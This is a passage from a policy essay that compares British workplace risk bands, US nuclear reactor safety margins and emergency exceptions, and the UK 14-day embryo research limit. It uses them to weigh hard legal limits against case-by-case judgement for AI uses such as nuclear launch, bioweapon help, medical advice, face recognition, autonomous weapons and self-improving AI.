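Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE's later *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the approach to other hazards at work, sorts risks into three bands.

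| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

In a factory with 200 workers, an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 per worker means about one death every five years, and a risk of 1 in a million means about one every 5,000 years. Between these two levels, an employer has to keep adding precautions until the next one would be out of proportion to the risk it removes.

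HSE based the upper limit for workers on the risks people already tolerated. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a risk of death above 1 in 1,000. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into another nuclear station, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general. These figures therefore reflect both what people will tolerate and what industry can achieve.

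The bands combine three approaches, each of which HSE found inadequate on its own. A fixed cap on risk can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. A duty to use the best available technology would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a plant that makes medicines.

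In practice, judgement settles nearly all cases. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", and in 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was below them in both construction (1 in 21,438) and farming and forestry (1 in 12,984). HSE also lists very few outright bans. One is on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control and industry had alternatives. One would expect a backstop to apply rarely, but these limits may also be too lax. HSE concedes that it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and that most industries do much better.

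HSE calls its figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", so the upper band is not quite a hard legal limit. British rules on hazardous substances came closer. For the most dangerous substances, employers had to keep exposure below a fixed maximum and reduce it further as far as was reasonably practicable, so meeting the maximum was not enough by itself. Combining a fixed limit with a duty to reduce risk further would help with the worry that AI companies will treat whatever a ban leaves out as officially safe.

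HSE also has a criterion for disasters, which treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of victims to define a catastrophic risk from AI, but does not say how unlikely such an event must be. Legislators could add a frequency, but they would struggle to enforce it. HSE can count deaths on building sites, while Anthropic could describe the remaining risk from its September model only as low but not negligible. When a probability is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. A law on AI would probably have to do the same at first, and define its upper band by the kind of act and its worst possible consequences.

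### Acting before the limit

American nuclear law adds a safety margin between the point where someone must act and the limit that must never be reached. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a reactor to have safety limits on variables such as temperature and pressure, to protect the barriers that hold in its radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a limit, the operating company must shut it down, tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and find the cause. The reactor may restart only when the NRC agrees.

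Automatic devices must act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. The regulation requires the kind of reasoning in this invented example. If the pressure limit were 1,000 units, and the instruments could be wrong by 20 and the pressure could rise another 30 before the device took effect, the company would have to set the device at 950 or lower. The regulation also sets minimum conditions for safety equipment. If a pump fails, the company must shut the reactor down or take a remedy that its licence allows, even if the temperature and pressure are normal.

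A company applying for a nuclear reactor licence proposes its own limits, based on its safety analysis, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes them into the licence. This uses the company's expertise but leaves the final decision to the regulator. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself when to resume a training run it has paused.

A law on AI could copy the safety margin used for reactors. Suppose it forbade releasing any model that scored above 80 on a test of help with biological weapons, that results varied by up to 5 points, and that one more round of training could add 15. The developer would then have to stop and consult the regulator at 60. However, a reactor's pressure rises continuously and instruments track it all the time, whereas developers test a model at intervals and may discover later that a better setup brings out much more ability. The margin would therefore have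 to be wide, which would delay more harmless work.

Strict limits can also hinder an emergency response. Until the early 1980s, American rules did not let a nuclear operator depart from its licence under any circumstances. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators needed to close off tanks of emergency cooling water to keep the nitrogen in them out of the reactor's core. Nobody had foreseen this need, and the licence prohibited closing off the tanks while the reactor was under substantial pressure. NRC (1982) described absolute compliance as a possible barrier to protecting the public and proposed an exception.

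HSE notes that operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by misreading their instruments and switching off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. An exception therefore had to let operators break a rule to protect the public without letting them break it whenever they thought they knew better.

The NRC's solution was to let an operator depart from the licence only in an emergency, when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. The operator must report the departure promptly, and the NRC reviews it afterwards. The proposal did not require an NRC official's consent, because that would have shifted responsibility from the operator to officials who might not be qualified to judge. The exception is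 now in force, and according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a licensed senior member of staff must approve each use. The newer reactor rules keep the exception, in *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British scientists may not keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses this research, the legal limit is 14 days or the appearance of the "primitive streak", whichever comes first. The streak marks the start of the stage at which an embryo forms its main layers of cells. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that around this time an embryo also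 loses the ability to split into twins, and so becomes a single individual.

People who disagree about the moral status of embryos can dispute whether either event matters. Warnock defended the number on more practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records without settling when life begins. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

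The 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted for decades, but this is weak evidence that a simple line can hold, because for most of that time nobody could have crossed it. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) reports that researchers could not keep embryos alive outside the body for more than about seven days. Several groups have since reached 12 or 13 days, and calls to move the limit followed. The period since then is a better test of the law. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are voluntary, removed its own ban on research beyond 14 days, while the British statute has not changed. This fits the idea that a law is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, although the society had no power to license anybody to go further.

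The rule may also have discouraged legal research. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that wants a longer limit, argues that scientists avoid projects that approach 14 days. This is plausible, since a small mistake in timing could be a crime, but the claim also supports the charity's case. If the charity is right, scientists added their own safety margin, and the law restricted research more than its wording suggests.

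In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days after a review that included a public dialogue. Research up to that point could show how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and might help to explain miscarriages. The Council's *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule* (2026) proposes 30 days as the legal maximum. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

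The Christian Institute, a campaign group, called the push for an extension "a moral outrage". Even someone with no religious objection might worry that the limit is moving just as it begins to restrict research. Day 14 marks a change in the embryo that some people consider morally important, whereas Greely defends a new limit of four or five weeks mainly because scientists can hardly obtain embryos of that age without growing them in the lab. That is a good reason to allow the research, but a limit based on scientific need will be hard to defend if scientists later need more.

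On the other hand, Parliament made its choice when the benefits of later research were hypothetical. New evidence is a legitimate reason to reconsider, and a public review followed by a vote is very different from a secret memorandum that redefines torture.

The 1990 limit applies to embryos, but scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble them. Greely treats the limits on these structures as a separate, unsettled question. A precise definition can be easy to enforce for decades and still fail to cover a new way of doing something similar.

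### Exceptions, reviews and who may move a line

The nuclear exception lets operators break the rule only to prevent the kind of harm that the rule exists to prevent, unlike most of the exceptions that AI companies have written for themselves. A law that forbade developers to connect an untested model to the internet could likewise let staff do so to stop an attack in progress, if a named senior person approved and the company reported it at once. Meeting a release date would not qualify. Neither would relaxing safeguards because a competitor has dropped its own, since that would add a second danger without stopping the first. Review after the event is reasonable when an operator has minutes to act, but a developer should need permission before taking a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

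Any limit on AI will need regular review, because the technology changes much faster than embryo research did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends a way to update the number and to replace the measure itself when it stops working. This would suit a limit on training compute, because a fixed limit permits more capable models every year.

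A review date is safer than an expiry date, because opponents can end an expiring ban just by delaying the vote to renew it, while a ban under review stays in force unless they persuade legislators to change it. But a review can also come too late. Researchers came within a day or two of Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, and years later the limit was still the same. Legislators could set a review for a fixed date or for when someone comes close to the limit, whichever is earlier.

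The Nuffield proposal sensibly divides the power to change a limit between Parliament, which would set the maximum, and a regulator with scientific knowledge, which would set stricter limits below it. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson wants more flexibility than the present law gives because he sees a "mismatch between the demands of science and the law". The two-level design would provide some of that flexibility without letting the regulator raise the maximum.

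There is a good case for making limits on AI harder to loosen than to tighten when the harm is irreversible. A legislature can later relax a limit that is too strict, but it cannot undo a disaster that a lax one allowed. An agency could be allowed to tighten a limit immediately, with the change lapsing after six months unless the legislature confirmed it. Only the legislature could loosen a limit, and only after independent experts had published their advice.

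This principle faces two objections. A limit that is too strict can also do permanent harm, for example by delaying a medicine that would have saved lives. And rules that are easy to add but hard to remove accumulate, and legislators may refuse to adopt a limit they fear they could never undo. HSE follows a milder version of the principle. When it modernises older safety laws, it must maintain or improve the standard of protection, and it tries to do the same with newer ones. It can still drop a rule if something else protects people equally well. An AI law could use the same test, so that a limit could be loosened, but only if whoever wanted to loosen it proved that people would be equally well protected. For harms that people can reverse, there is little reason to treat loosening and tightening differently.

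### Six cases

The conditions give fairly clear answers for some uses of AI and very unclear ones for others.

| Act | Extreme or irreversible harm | Usable definition | Few legitimate exceptions | Detection before harm | Pressure to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI order a nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | At home, but hardly abroad | Strong in a crisis |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Yes | For flagrant cases | For flagrant cases | Partly | Strong |
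| Giving medical advice | Usually limited to one patient | No | No | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Live face recognition by police | Serious, but often reversible | Yes | No | Mostly | Strong |
| Using autonomous weapons | Varies | Disputed | Disputed | Hardly | Very strong in war |
| Letting AI improve itself | Possibly | Not yet | No | Only from inside the company | Very strong |

Nuclear launch is the clearest case for a hard limit. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system might have started a war. Hardly any benefit of automation could outweigh that risk, and a rule that only a human may order a launch is easy to state.

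Governments have said they agree, but have accepted few binding limits. The passage on human control in the US defence authorisation act for 2025 is a statement of policy with no penalty. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen talks, Scott Bessent described a broader understanding on military decisions, but it remains unwritten. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not a party to either.

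Congress could turn its policy into a prohibition without waiting for a treaty, because the United States gains little from an automatic launch system even if a rival builds one. Some might object that a country whose leaders could die in a surprise attack needs an automatic response to deter one. Others would consider the rule too weak, since a president with a few minutes to decide may follow a computer's advice. A ban on automatic launch would leave that problem to judgement about how warning systems present evidence.

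Helping someone make a biological weapon also calls for a hard limit, but a narrower one than the danger might suggest. Jackson and colleagues point out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. In flagrant cases, a law could instead forbid developers to offer a model that reliably gives unvetted users working instructions for listed pathogens. An independent laboratory would have to test each model before release, and the model would have to score below the forbidden level by a safety margin.

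The life sciences' policies on "dual-use research of concern" offer a precedent for handling everything near that line. Jackson and colleagues call them the most technically mature attempt to govern such capabilities by thresholds. The policies grew out of a report that named kinds of experiment that need special review, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and they do not ban these experiments outright. Vetted biologists could use a more capable AI model on similar terms. People who think filters will always fail would go further and ban the capability. Others think textbooks already provide most of the help, and would leave even the flagrant cases to ordinary criminal law.

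Medical advice is the clearest case for judgement. Wrong advice can kill, but usually one patient at a time, and regulators can learn from errors and correct them. If the loss from a harmful answer is 100 in the earlier illustration, review loses 0.595 per act and a ban still loses 4.95. A system that advises millions of people can cause many deaths in total, which is a reason to supervise it closely and withdraw a bad product quickly, but a reason to ban it only if it does more harm than good overall. A legislature might still forbid a few acts, such as letting a chatbot prescribe opioids without a doctor.

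Live face recognition is harder to classify because people disagree about what the harm is. If the main harm is mistaken arrest, safeguards can reduce it. If the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, cameras scanning a crowd of 50,000 would flag about five innocent people, and officers could check each match before acting. That supports a rule like the EU's, which forbids most police use but lets a judge authorise it for a few purposes. If the main harm is that people stop attending protests because cameras might identify them, it occurs even when every match is correct. A judge's approval then does little to prevent it, and a complete ban makes more sense.

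A general ban on autonomous weapons would fail several of the conditions for a hard limit. Guns that defend ships have automatically selected and fired at incoming missiles for decades, and few people want to ban them. The only difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an enemy could not verify. The pressure to change that setting would be greatest when jamming cut the drone off from its operator. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower limit on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those that target people. A ban on targeting people would spare missile defences and be easier to define, but it would not be easier to verify.

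The disagreement over that narrower ban is partly moral. Some people would allow a machine to choose human targets if it killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, so they favour judging each case on the evidence. Others think no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and they accept no exceptions. Tests of accuracy will not settle this question, which the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left open.

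Perhaps the strongest arguments both for and against a hard limit concern self-improving AI. The harm could be extreme and companies are under intense pressure, but nobody has a definition that separates the dangerous part from the ordinary work that AI already does. A legislature could set firm limits on steps that inspectors can check, rather than impose a broad ban. It could forbid developers to start a large training run without a named person's approval, or to give a model control over its own monitoring. An agency would judge the rest, with access to company records and the power to halt a run.

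People who expect self-improvement to lead quickly to a system that nobody can control will find this much too weak. In the illustration, they put the damage from a harmful act at 10,000 or far more, while people who expect slower progress and time to correct mistakes might put it at 1,000. Both groups could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions. They could also agree to place inspectors inside the companies, which both a ban and case-by-case review would need.
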